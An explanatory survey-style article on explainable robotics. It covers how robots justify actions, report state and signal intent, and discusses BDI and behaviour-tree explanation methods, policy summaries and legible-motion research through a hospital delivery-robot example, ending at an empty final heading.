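# Explainable robotics: how robots explain their behaviour and communicate their intent

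## What explainable robotics studies

Explainable robotics studies how a robot can help the people around it understand why it acted, what it perceives and what it will do next. Most of the work belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots perceive, understand and work with each other. The research also draws on artificial intelligence and on the psychology of how people explain each other's behaviour.

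Imagine a hospital delivery robot carrying blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. At a junction, the short corridor lies straight ahead, but the robot turns left into a longer one. Hospitals do use such robots. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a hospital near Seattle introduced a 300-pound robot named Moxi in the summer of 2023 to carry bloodwork, supplies and medication. The article says an intensive-care nurse there saw it get lost in corridors and hesitate in front of lifts until it needed a human handler. In *How Socio-Technical Factors Can Undermine Expectations of Human-Robot Cooperation in Hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup observed kitchen staff and porters doing their daily rounds among transport robots in the basement of a Danish hospital.

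Four people might ask about the turn, each for a different reason. The nurse who sent the samples wants to know whether they will still arrive in time and whether she has to do anything. A visitor coming the other way, who has never heard of the robot, wants to know on which side it will pass him and perhaps whether its cameras are recording. An engineer wants the sensor reading or the setting that produced the turn. If the robot knocks somebody over in the longer corridor, an accident investigator will need a timed record of what the sensors registered and what the software did with it. A sentence about a blocked corridor might be enough for the nurse but would be nearly useless to the investigator. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that accounts for such differences by setting a separate scale of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each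 of five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

### How a robot chooses its next action

What the robot can tell any of these people depends on how it chooses its actions. Roboticists call the rule that determines the robot's next action from what it perceives a policy, whether the rule is written by hand or learned. In *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, Setchi, Banitalebi Dehkordi and Khan (2020) adopt a definition under which a robot is autonomous to the extent that it can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and act to reach a goal without outside control.

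In a conventional robot, separate pieces of software handle these steps. Perception software turns camera and laser readings into a map with obstacles on it. A task planner breaks the order to deliver the samples into a sequence of skills, such as driving to the ward, asking someone to load the tray and driving to the laboratory. A route planner then searches the map for the best path, which may depend on crowding as well as distance, and a controller turns that path into wheel speeds many times a second. Any of them could have caused the left turn. The perception software may have registered a reflection on the polished floor as an obstacle, staff may have marked the short corridor as closed during visiting hours, the route planner may give crowding a heavy weight, or the controller may have failed to follow a path that led straight on.

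A modular robot leaves traces that people can inspect. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that generates explanations for modular robots, gives the planned path as an example of an informative signal between modules. Because the path exists before the robot moves, it can show what the robot intends to do as well as help explain what it did. The robot in the paper also keeps logs and a status for each skill, such as waiting or failed. But the person asking for an explanation does not know which module to ask about. Love and colleagues note that lay people ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, not why pose estimation (the step that works out an object's or a person's position and orientation) failed. An explanation system therefore has to connect the general question to the right trace.

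A learned policy can replace most of this chain. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. When it receives an image of the junction and outputs a left turn, no log entry records that the corridor was blocked, and there is no planned route to inspect unless the designers have added one. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a similar limit for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to earn reward. Inspecting such a policy shows which action it pairs with which situation, but the only reason available is that the action should maximise total reward, which would apply to everything the robot does. An explainer can often look up a modular robot's reason for an action, but it will usually have to reconstruct the reason for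 a learned policy's action, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

### Past action, present state, future intent

In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) review work on embodied agents, meaning robots and virtual characters that interact with people face to face. They define an agent's explainability as its ability to provide information about its inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how and why it behaves as it does. That information can concern the agent's reasoning (justification), view of the environment (internal state) or plans (intent).

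These correspond fairly well to past, present and future. After the turn, the delivery robot can report that it went left because a trolley stood in the way. While it waits at the junction, it can show that it has detected an obstacle eight metres ahead. Before it moves, it can flash a light on its left side, or announce that it is going to the laboratory by the other route. A justification after the turn helps the nurse judge the robot's next detour and the investigator reconstruct this one, but only a signal before the movement can help the visitor step aside in time.

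These three categories overlap, and some questions fit none of them. Sakai and Nagai imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked why, the robot could answer that the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or that the user will then have a cold drink left for when he goes out later. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these two senses of "why" "how come?" and "what for?", and an answer to "what for?" justifies an action by stating an intent. An example that fits no category comes from Winfield and colleagues, who would like a care robot to be able to answer "what would you do if I fell down?" This question is about the robot's policy, rather than a past action or current plan.

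An explanation tells a person why a robot acted, or did not act, in a certain way. Intent communication is any signal, with or without words, by which a robot tells people, before it acts, what it is set to do or achieve. The literature also uses "explanation" to cover both, so it helps to keep the two terms distinct.

### Explaining an output and explaining an agent

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) developed mostly around explaining classifications. A network labels a picture as a zebra or a patient as having influenza, and researchers look for the features of the input that produced the label, such as the stripes or the joint pain. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) calls this data-driven explanation and contrasts it with goal-driven explanation, in which an agent or robot explains its own behaviour to a lay user. The picture contains everything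 needed to explain the zebra label, but a robot's left turn makes sense only in light of its destination, the available routes, the state of the corridor and what the robot will do after the turn.

Sakai and Nagai leave data-driven methods out of their survey because they consider them useful for debugging a model but not a direct contribution to research on robots that make decisions in close contact with people. Anjomshoae and colleagues also leave them out. That is a reasonable way to limit a review, but goal-driven and data-driven explanations are harder to separate in a real robot. If the perception software mistook a reflection for a trolley, "the corridor was blocked" is a good goal-driven explanation based on a false premise, and the engineer needs data-driven methods to find out where the premise came from. Love and colleagues use both kinds in one machine. A language model that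 reads the task plan explains planning decisions, while LIME, a method that ranks the inputs to a decision by their influence, explains a skill that recommends pizza recipes. The two are even harder to separate in a VLA, where one network is both the black box and the agent with the goal.

### What a body adds

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives two reasons why robots are harder to explain than other AI systems. Robots act physically on their surroundings, so a wider range of behaviour may need explaining. People also ascribe human-like attributes to robots, which changes what people believe and expect.

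A robot's body also gives it ways to communicate that a program on a screen lacks. The delivery robot could turn its head towards the left corridor, or point at the trolley if it had an arm. Wallkötter and colleagues separate task actions, which serve the goal, from communicative actions, which inform people, and observe that a single movement can do both. Legible motion uses this idea to show an observer early on where the robot is heading. People also read meaning into movement that nobody designed to carry any. A nurse can tell that a robot shuttling between lift doors is in trouble. Even so, the researchers whose papers Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed relied heavily on words. Twelve of the papers used text on a display and five used speech, and the reviewers were surprised that none studied beeps or tone of voice.

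People who share a space with a robot have little time to interpret its behaviour. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis can read it again or order another test, but the visitor in the corridor may have only a second or two, and a misunderstanding can end in a collision. Sakai and Nagai point out that a team of people and robots at a disaster site may have no time for explanations, so it may be better for the robot to follow a plan that people already expect. They add that "what are you doing?" is hardly worth asking of a classifier whose task everybody knows, but is often worth asking of a robot, because people and robots do not share a body, background knowledge or context.

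People understand one another by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, and Anjomshoae and colleagues cite research which finds that they do the same with robots. If a robot does not explain its behaviour, the user makes up an explanation, which may not match anything in the software. In the Proof News report, the nurse who watched Moxi struggle calls the robot "her", which is probably harmless as a figure of speech. It is more of a problem if the visitor assumes that the delivery robot has seen him because its "face" points his way, when the sensors that detect people sit near the floor.

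### How the area took shape

Machines that can explain their decisions date back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems in a specialist field. One of them, MYCIN, advised on the diagnosis of infectious diseases and let users ask specific questions about how it had reached a decision. According to Wallkötter and colleagues, explainable embodied agents continue this line of work with the added aim of acting autonomously among people.

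Research on explainable agents and robots grew quickly towards the end of the 2010s. Of the 62 papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, 2 date from 2009 and 18 from 2018. In March 2018 the main HRI conference, in Chicago, hosted a full-day workshop called *Explainable Robotic Systems*. Its organisers were concerned that people base their mental models of robots (their beliefs about how a robot works and what it will do) on their interactions with living beings. Such models may be wrong, and may lead people to trust a robot too much or too little.

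Two years later Setchi and colleagues presented Explainable Robotics as a new research area, "almost completely absent from discussions about future technologies". They argued for treating it separately because people expect more explanation from a robot than from a human expert in the same role. Patients seldom question a physician, they suggest, but would expect reasons from a robot that guides their rehabilitation exercises. The area was less new than this implies. The record of the 2018 workshop already lists "explainable robotics" as a keyword, and researchr lists an article by Robin Murphy, "Explainable robotics in science fiction", in *Science Robotics* volume 4, issue 37. Setchi and colleagues contributed a definition and a list of research challenges.

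*Introduction to the Special Issue on Explainable Robotic Systems* (de Graaf, Dragan and colleagues, 2021) opened a special issue of the journal *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in September 2021. The *Explainable Robotics* workshop at the 2023 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) brought together people who design legible behaviour, people who apply XAI techniques to robots, and people who generate explanations for robots at different levels of autonomy. It also invited roboticists who had needed their own techniques, because the organisers suspected that explanation methods for software agents may not suit robots. Not all contributors agreed that robots need to be explicable, and one accepted paper had the subtitle "why robots may not have to be explicable after all".

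*Interactive and Explainable Robot Learning* (Seraj, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a 292-page monograph, is the most extensive recent treatment. It defines the area differently, covering only systems that learn, and it combines explanation with interaction, so that a person who teaches or corrects a robot also gets feedback from it. Safety, ethics and evaluation each have a chapter, but no chapter title mentions intent. A delivery robot with a hand-written route planner would fall outside the monograph's focus, though the nurse and the visitor would ask the same questions about it.

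### An unsettled vocabulary

The field has no agreed name for its subject. Wallkötter and colleagues sorted the papers in their review by the term each used in its title.

| Term in the title | Papers | What authors mean by it (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | How well an interface lets an operator perceive, comprehend and project what is going on; revealing to a human teacher what the teacher does not know about the robot |
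| Explainability | 9 | Describing a policy and responding to human collaborators; bringing a person's model of the robot into line with the robot's own |
| Expressivity | 3 | Making hidden information visible, including what the robot cannot do |
| Understandability | 2 | Making intentions clear enough for people to collaborate |
| Predictability | 2 | Much the same idea, built on a representation of hidden states |
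| Communicability | 2 | Expressing objectives so that users correctly anticipate behaviour |
| None of these | 5 | Titles that name an application or some other quality |

Two papers use both "transparency" and "explainability", so they count twice. The review's table lists 33 references, although its text gives the number of papers as 32. Wallkötter and colleagues find the definitions fundamentally compatible because they all concern a capability of the agent, aim to reveal its inner workings, and have a human audience.

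That agreement is limited, because authors relate explainability to transparency in different ways. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. Other authors treat the two words as near-synonyms. Anjomshoae and colleagues add readability, legibility and explicability to the list of related terms, without trying to distinguish them.

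Word choice also affects which research a review finds. Wallkötter and colleagues selected only from papers with some form of "transparent", "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title, abstract or keywords, so they would have missed a study that used only the term "legible motion". Anjomshoae and colleagues, who covered nearly the same decade, included only robots that communicate explicitly. This excluded explicable robots, which avoid the need for an explanation by choosing plans that people already expect. Neither review therefore shows how much work exists on robots that make their intentions clear through movement.

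## Explaining what a robot has done

Both reviews cover robots that explain their actions in words afterwards. Much of this work draws on research into how people explain one another's behaviour, especially research by the psychologist Bertram Malle.

### Reasons and causes

According to Malle, how people explain a behaviour depends on whether they regard it as intentional. They explain intentional behaviour with reason explanations, which cite the beliefs and desires in light of which someone acted. If a hospital porter takes the long corridor on purpose, his colleagues might say that he believed the short corridor was closed, or that he wanted to avoid the visitors. People explain unintentional behaviour with causal explanations, which cite something that brought it about regardless of what the person believed or wanted. If the porter slips and lands against the wall, the cause is the wet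 floor. In a machine, it could be a fault. Malle adds the causal history of reasons, which covers whatever lies behind the beliefs and desires themselves. For example, the porter may want to avoid visitors because he learned the job at a hospital that insisted on it.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle extended the account to robots. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the same framework they use for human behaviour.

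The nurse might ask the delivery robot, "Why did you not take the short corridor?" A causal answer would be "My wheels slipped on the wet floor at the junction, and I ended up facing the other way." She can then have somebody mop the floor, and she has no reason to expect the detour tomorrow. A reason answer would be "I believed that a trolley was blocking the corridor, and I wanted to deliver the samples by ten." She can then check whether the trolley is there. If it is, she can expect the robot to return to the short route once someone moves it. If the corridor is empty, the robot acted sensibly on a false belief, and she should report a perception problem instead of complaining about the route.

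In that last case, both kinds of explanation are true of the same turn. A reflection on the floor caused the belief, and the belief was the robot's reason for turning.

### Contrast and selection

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil. If a nurse asks a robot why it took the long corridor instead of the short one, the foil is the short corridor. The robot could answer, "A trolley was blocking the short corridor. If it had been clear, I would have gone that way." The nurse can then move the trolley before the next delivery.

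A different foil needs a different answer. If she asks why the robot did not wait at the junction, the trolley explains little, because it would have been there in either case. The ten o'clock deadline explains why the robot drove round instead of waiting. So whether an answer gives reasons or causes, the contrast determines which of the many true ones belong in it.

Miller also found that explanations are selective. The full cause of the left turn includes the floor plan, the battery level, how heavily the route planner weighs crowding and when the nurse placed her order. People rarely expect all of that, and settle on one or two causes, with some bias in how they choose. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) found that causal relevance, roughly how much a belief contributed to the action, was the single best predictor of which beliefs people attributed to somebody they observed.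 Probabilities matter less than causes, on Miller's reading of the evidence, so "there was an 85% chance of an obstruction" would satisfy the nurse only if she also heard what the obstruction was.

There is fairly little evidence that people benefit from contrastive explanations, which say why a robot did one thing rather than another. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generated such explanations for robots that plan under uncertainty and tested them with 100 online participants. They reported that the explanations improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort. More recent evidence suggests that people seldom state the contrast. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) collected 1,800 explanations that people would expect from a household robot, and only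 two mentioned an alternative action. However, the participants were asked only "Why did the robot do it?", without any mention of an alternative. Perhaps people leave the contrast for the listener to infer, which is easier between two people than between a person and a robot.

### From a belief-desire-intention program

Some robots run on software that already uses Malle's vocabulary. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores what the robot takes to be true, the goals it is pursuing and the plans it has committed to. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe how such programs usually generate explanations. The program logs past mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm picks out the beliefs and goals behind an action. They note that not everything in the log makes a helpful explanation.

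Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a way to choose what to explain. In their example, someone asks a kitchen robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it first drives to the dishwasher and opens the door.

The program has to detect which actions will look odd to the user. For each action, it keeps a set of the actions that the user expects to come next. When the robot adopts a plan, the program checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is not in the first one's set, the program marks it for explanation and adds it to the set. Programmers can fill the sets in advance with obvious pairs, such as opening a door and driving through it. They can also keep separate sets for different users, because someone who did not give the robot its order may not know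 why it is coming into the kitchen.

Next, the program picks the key contextual factors. Every plan has conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and one plan can be part of another, as opening the dishwasher if necessary is part of storing a used cup. The program gathers the conditions from these nested plans, then looks ahead for the first action that would change one of those conditions. In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and the action is opening it. The last step is to put the result into words, for instance "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it first."

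The design rests on a survey of 33 students, researchers and academics. They read descriptions of household tasks in which a robot did something unexpected, and rated six possible explanations each time. (The more an action surprised them, the likelier they were to want an explanation at all.)

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
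| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action alone | 1.53 |

The goal scored low even though it is a good reason in Malle's sense. But the user gave the order and already knows the goal. "Because I am delivering the samples" would be just as useless to the nurse. The ratings came from academics who read the sentences on a screen, and none of the sentences came from the algorithms, which Wang and colleagues ran only in a software prototype.

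The method has two weaknesses in the hospital corridor example. First, the sets of expected actions record which action follows which, but not why. Once the robot has explained a left turn caused by a trolley, it will not explain a left turn a week later, even if it is turning because staff have closed the corridor. Second, the search for an action that changes a condition works better for the dishwasher example than for the detour. Driving round a trolley does not move it, so the search may continue to the end of the delivery and return a long list of actions, the kind of unnecessary detail that the survey participants rated lower.

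### From a behaviour tree

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the software works through from left to right, rather than on stored beliefs or goals. For the delivery robot, the relevant part could be a "fallback" node with two branches, which tries the second branch if the first fails. The left branch is a sequence, which fails as soon as one of its steps fails. Its steps are to check that the short corridor is clear and then drive along it. The right branch is to drive along the long corridor. When a trolley is in the way, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the robot takes the long corridor.

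An engineer can read this off the diagram, but a nurse probably cannot. Earlier methods could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up the tree, but had no answer to why the robot had not done something else. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer such questions by working out what would have had to be different. The method goes as follows:

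1. While the robot works, the program records each change in the robot's data about the world and the result of every node that it runs.
2. The program turns the tree into a causal graph. Each node contributes variables for whether it ran, what result it returned and, if it is an action node, what it decided to do. The rules of the tree supply links between them. Engineers supply the rest: which data each check or action reads and changes, and how those data affect one another.
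3. The question becomes a fact and a foil about the same variable. In the nurse's case the fact is that the action "drive along the short corridor" did not run, and the foil is that it did.
4. The program restores the situation at the time in question. It then changes one variable at a time, among those that could have influenced the outcome, and recalculates what follows. If a change produces the foil, the variable's real value counts as a reason.
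5. If no single change is enough, the program tries pairs and then larger combinations up to a set limit. It returns all the explanations of the smallest size that works.

For the short corridor, this would give two reasons: the check failed, and the data showed the corridor as not clear. The nurse could then ask why the corridor was not clear, and the program would repeat the search one step further back, going into earlier passes through the tree if necessary.

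Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place questions of the form "why this instead of that?" on the top rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Only three of the nine approaches to robot explanation in their summary table reach the top rung.

To test the method, Love and colleagues altered one variable at the start of a simulated run, found the first point where the robot behaved differently and asked the program why. In randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 alterations changed the behaviour, and the explanations included the altered variable in all of those cases. They then simulated a robot that leads memory exercises, with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables. The program's explanations again included the altered variable every time, over 196 runs, and took about half a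 second per question on average. Two language models given the same information found the altered variable in 6% to 53% of runs.

The perfect score confirms only that the program works as designed. The search tries setting the altered variable back to its original value, which is bound to restore the original behaviour in a deterministic simulation with a correct causal graph. The test does not show how well the method would work with noisy sensors or if an engineer forgot a link, and the paper shows that a missing link hides valid explanations. The method also does not select explanations in Miller's sense. In the memory exercise it returned nearly ten explanations per question on average, and as many as 37 in some runs. Love and colleagues suggest filters to narrow these down, but they have not tested the explanations on users.

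### From a learned policy

A policy learned by trial and error contains neither stored plans nor a tree, so an explainer usually has to work from the policy's behaviour. One approach is to record many situations and the action the policy chose in each, and to label each situation in terms a person would understand, such as "trolley ahead" or "visiting hours". A program then looks for the shortest combination of labels that covers all the situations in which the robot turned left and none of the others. The robot might then tell the nurse, "I turn left here when there is something in the short corridor or when it is visiting time."

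Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, presented an early system that let robots summarise their policies and answer general and specific questions from the people working with them. It handled both hand-written rules and policies from reinforcement learning. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), its evaluation compared the generated descriptions with experts' descriptions. Later work has looked more closely at what people learn from a summary. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a method from classroom teaching in which people watch demonstrations of the robot, describe what they think its policy is, and also see it behave badly on purpose. A user study examines how well they can then predict the policy.

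A summary helps the nurse predict tomorrow's route, but it answers a question about this morning less well, because she still has to find out which of the two conditions applied. Somebody also has to choose the labels. If the network reacts to glare on the floor and no label covers glare, the summary will attribute the turn to whichever label happens to coincide with it. A VLA takes in whole camera images and free-form instructions, so even listing the situations a summary should cover would be hard.

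### Explaining a failure so that someone can fix it

When a robot fails, the person beside it often wants to get it going again. A nurse who finds a delivery robot motionless in front of a lift can help if it says, "I have called the lift three times, but a bed is in front of the door and I cannot get past." She learns what the robot was trying to do, what it has tried and what is stopping it, none of which she would learn from "navigation failed". Wang and colleagues cite research by Das, Banerjee and Chernova, who found in 2021 that information about context and recent actions improved people's understanding, especially when they had to help a robot recover.

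The obstacle also has to be something she can change, a property called actionability. "If it had been after visiting hours, I would have gone straight on" may be a correct counterfactual, but she can only wait. Love and colleagues list actionability among the properties their search does not yet take into account.

A robot may be able to ask for help more quickly with a gesture than with words. In the position paper *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos (2023) imagines a goldsmith whose robot assistant cannot grasp a measuring tool because it is too close. The robot moves its arm twice to show that it is stuck, and the goldsmith passes it the tool. Kontogiorgos stresses that the robot must first detect that something has gone wrong, and that the user's face and gaze can provide the evidence.

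A robot often does not detect that it has failed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights*, studied a mobile robot that had picked up the wrong object, made a detour round something on the floor and put a part into the wrong section of a tray. Some of the objects had since been replaced, so people could not tell what had happened by looking. The robot's software had registered the part it picked up as the right one, so the robot could not report the mistake.

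Han and colleagues had the robot review its actions by physically repeating them in some conditions, and by speaking or projecting markers such as arrows just before the key action in others. Before the detour, it said that it "didn't go straight to the caddy table because there was something on the floor". The researchers measured whether and how fast participants worked out the missing cause, and how confident they were. In these 2022 results, physical replay combined with speech and projection worked best overall. Speech alone was best for working out where the robot had put the part, and arrows alone were best for working out what the surroundings had looked like. The paper doesn't report the number of participants or any effect sizes.

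The replay works because a person watching it can see what the robot failed to perceive, such as the gripper going down over the wrong object. The newer BDI and behaviour-tree methods still need a person to catch such mistakes. If the robot mistook the object for the right part, they would explain that it picked up the object because it was the right part.

### The dispute over beliefs and desires

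One objection to letting a robot say "I believed" is that the phrase may mislead people about what the robot can do. The robot may have only a few squares on a map marked as occupied, but a nurse who hears that it "believed" a trolley was in the way may assume that it can recognise a trolley, would notice if someone moved it, and could tell a trolley from a patient on the floor. Thellman and Ziemke use the term "perceptual belief problem" for the gap between what a robot can perceive and know and what people think it can. Kopecka and Such adopt the term and suggest that less human-like explanations might help to close the gap.

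The standard reply is that people use these terms anyway, so a robot that avoids them will only be harder to understand. Kopecka and Such's own study is some of the best evidence for this. Published in December 2025, it surveyed 180 people in the UK in November 2023. Each participant saw a picture of Toyota's Human Support Robot, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks like a woman. On a 100-point scale of human-like appearance, these robots score about 10, 46 and 97 respectively. Participants read descriptions of ten household chores the robot had done and wrote down the explanation they would expect from it. The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a human mental capacity such as thinking, perceiving or wanting.

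Most explanations were anthropomorphic for all three robots (64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). The link with the robot's appearance was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Feelings came up only four times in the whole set.

These percentages depend heavily on how the explanations were coded. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implies a desire. Neither contains a mental verb, and someone could say much the same of a thermostat. The study shows that people expect explanations structured as reasons, but it is weaker evidence that they expect a robot to talk about its beliefs. As Kopecka and Such point out, it also does not show which explanations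 people would prefer or find useful.

Describing robots in mental terms can mislead people, even if everybody does it. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) points out that whether a person attributes a belief to a robot depends on what the person believes about the robot, not on what is going on inside it. A sincere attribution can therefore still lead the person to expect the wrong behaviour.

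How misleading "believed" is depends partly on the software. In a BDI program, "I believed that the corridor was blocked" refers to an entry that an engineer can look up. A VLA may contain nothing that corresponds to it. But the nurse can tell from "believed" that the robot might be wrong, which she cannot tell from "the corridor was blocked". She can also tell this from "My scanner registered an obstacle in the corridor", which avoids the mental language and identifies what to have checked. Kopecka and Such think that plainer explanations like this might be particularly useful for robots that look very human. In their survey, though, the more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to explain itself in such technical terms.

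## Choosing motion and plans that people can understand

The nurse asked about the left turn because it surprised her. A robot can avoid some of these questions by choosing movements and plans that people can follow as they happen. This matters even more for the visitor, who has to decide which way to step before the robot could finish explaining itself. Some methods shape a single movement and others a whole plan, but all depend on estimating what the person watching believes.

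### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it closely matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the motion.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. Someone who knows which bottle is the target expects the hand to go straight to it. But the first half of a straight reach looks much the same for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, an onlooker can tell sooner which bottle it will pick up, though someone who already knew may wonder about the detour.

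Predictable motion is the most likely motion given the robot's goal, while legible motion maximises the probability of the true goal given the motion. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that the two coincide when an efficient path to the true goal would be a very inefficient way to reach any other. For example, driving straight towards one end of a corridor is both predictable and legible, because a robot heading for the other end would not go that way. They conflict when the possible goals lie in roughly the same direction.

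### A model of the observer

To plan legible motion, the robot needs an estimate of what an observer would infer from it. Dragan and colleagues based theirs on the principle of rational action, a psychological account on which people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Every path has a cost, such as its length. After watching the robot move from its start S to a point Q, the observer considers how efficient that movement would be for each possible goal G:

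P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp[−C(S→Q) − C*(Q→G)] / exp[−C*(S→G)]

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and C* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. The fraction equals 1 if the robot has followed a lowest-cost path towards G, and it shrinks as the detour grows. Dividing each goal's score by the sum of all the scores turns the scores into probabilities.

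The following example uses invented numbers. A robot starts at (0, 0) on a floor measured in metres and is going to B at (1, 4). The observer considers B and another goal, A at (−1, 4), equally likely. The cost is path length. Both goals are 4.12 m from the start, and the path so far is the same for either goal, so these terms cancel and only the remaining distances matter.

| Path to B | Point reached | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Probability of B | Length of whole path |
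|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0.5, 2) | 2.50 m | 2.06 m | 0.61 | 4.12 m |
| Bowed to the right | (1.5, 2) | 3.20 m | 2.06 m | 0.76 | 4.56 m |

By travelling about 11% farther, the robot raises the observer's confidence from 0.61 to 0.76 while it still has half the room to cross. A planner scores a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving the early part the most weight, then adjusts the path to raise that score. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this score, with path length as the cost, as in the example.

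Because the cost so far cancels, the formula does not penalise detours, however long. A path through (3, 2) would raise the probability of B to 0.84 but make the trip 56% longer, and a real observer would probably think the robot was lost. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore added a trust region, a limit on how surprising the planned motion could be. In their 2013 studies with novice users, legibility rose significantly within that limit. Beyond it, the motion confused people and made them less confident about where the robot was going.

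### What happened when people watched

In the original 2013 experiments, participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching motion, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The results supported the observer models and confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) then tested a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reported gains in performance, trust and comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) reports that participants in the 2015 collaboration study had to act on their own guess about the robot's goal, and that they preferred legible motion to predictable motion. Legibility ought to help most in this situation, because participants who already knew the goal would have had little use for the exaggerated movement.

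Later studies have found benefits in other tasks, but also drawbacks. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while software infers what the person is trying to reach and helps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested motion that showed users which goal the software had inferred, so that they could stop steering once they saw it was right. Users' effort fell by 27%, less than the 47% in an earlier simulation, and the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

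Goyal and colleagues compared four kinds of legible motion with ordinary collision avoidance in a hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people from a university walked back and forth, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. All five methods used the same control framework.

| Version | What the motion conveys | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Seconds between a settled pass and closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
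|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | The passing side that is already emerging, exaggerated | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | The side the person seems less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | A side chosen at random before the encounter | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No legibility | Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Goal-based | The end of the hallway the robot is heading for | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

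The goal-based version, which is the closest to the 2013 formulation, did worst. In a corridor, the most legible path to the far end is straight down the middle, and participants complained that the robot took the same path as they did. Which end it was heading for must have been clear, but they needed to know on which side it would pass. Participants rated the two adaptive versions significantly more competent than the other three, and they walked more smoothly beside robots that signalled a side.

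It is less clear that they did so because they had understood the robot's intent. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could tell "quickly and accurately" where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. After the main analysis, the researchers added a measure of how early in each pass the predicted gap between robot and person came to stay above 0.8 metres. But a robot that moves aside early widens this gap whether or not the person has inferred anything, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that clear signalling and simply getting out of the way are difficult to separate here. The fixed-side robot provides some evidence for signalling, because people walked more smoothly beside it than beside the goal-based robot, even though it chose its side without regard to the person or to local custom.

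Other recent work generates legible motion with learned policies. A diffusion model produces a movement by gradually refining random noise, and Legibility Diffuser steers this process towards legible results. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises it for needing hand-tuned weights and for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. For instance, a robot reaching for the only bottle on a table does not need to swing its hand wide. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a newer method that matches Legibility Diffuser on computed legibility scores. The hallway results are a reason to be careful with such scores, because a path can score well for revealing a destination that nobody needs to know.

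### Plans that people expect

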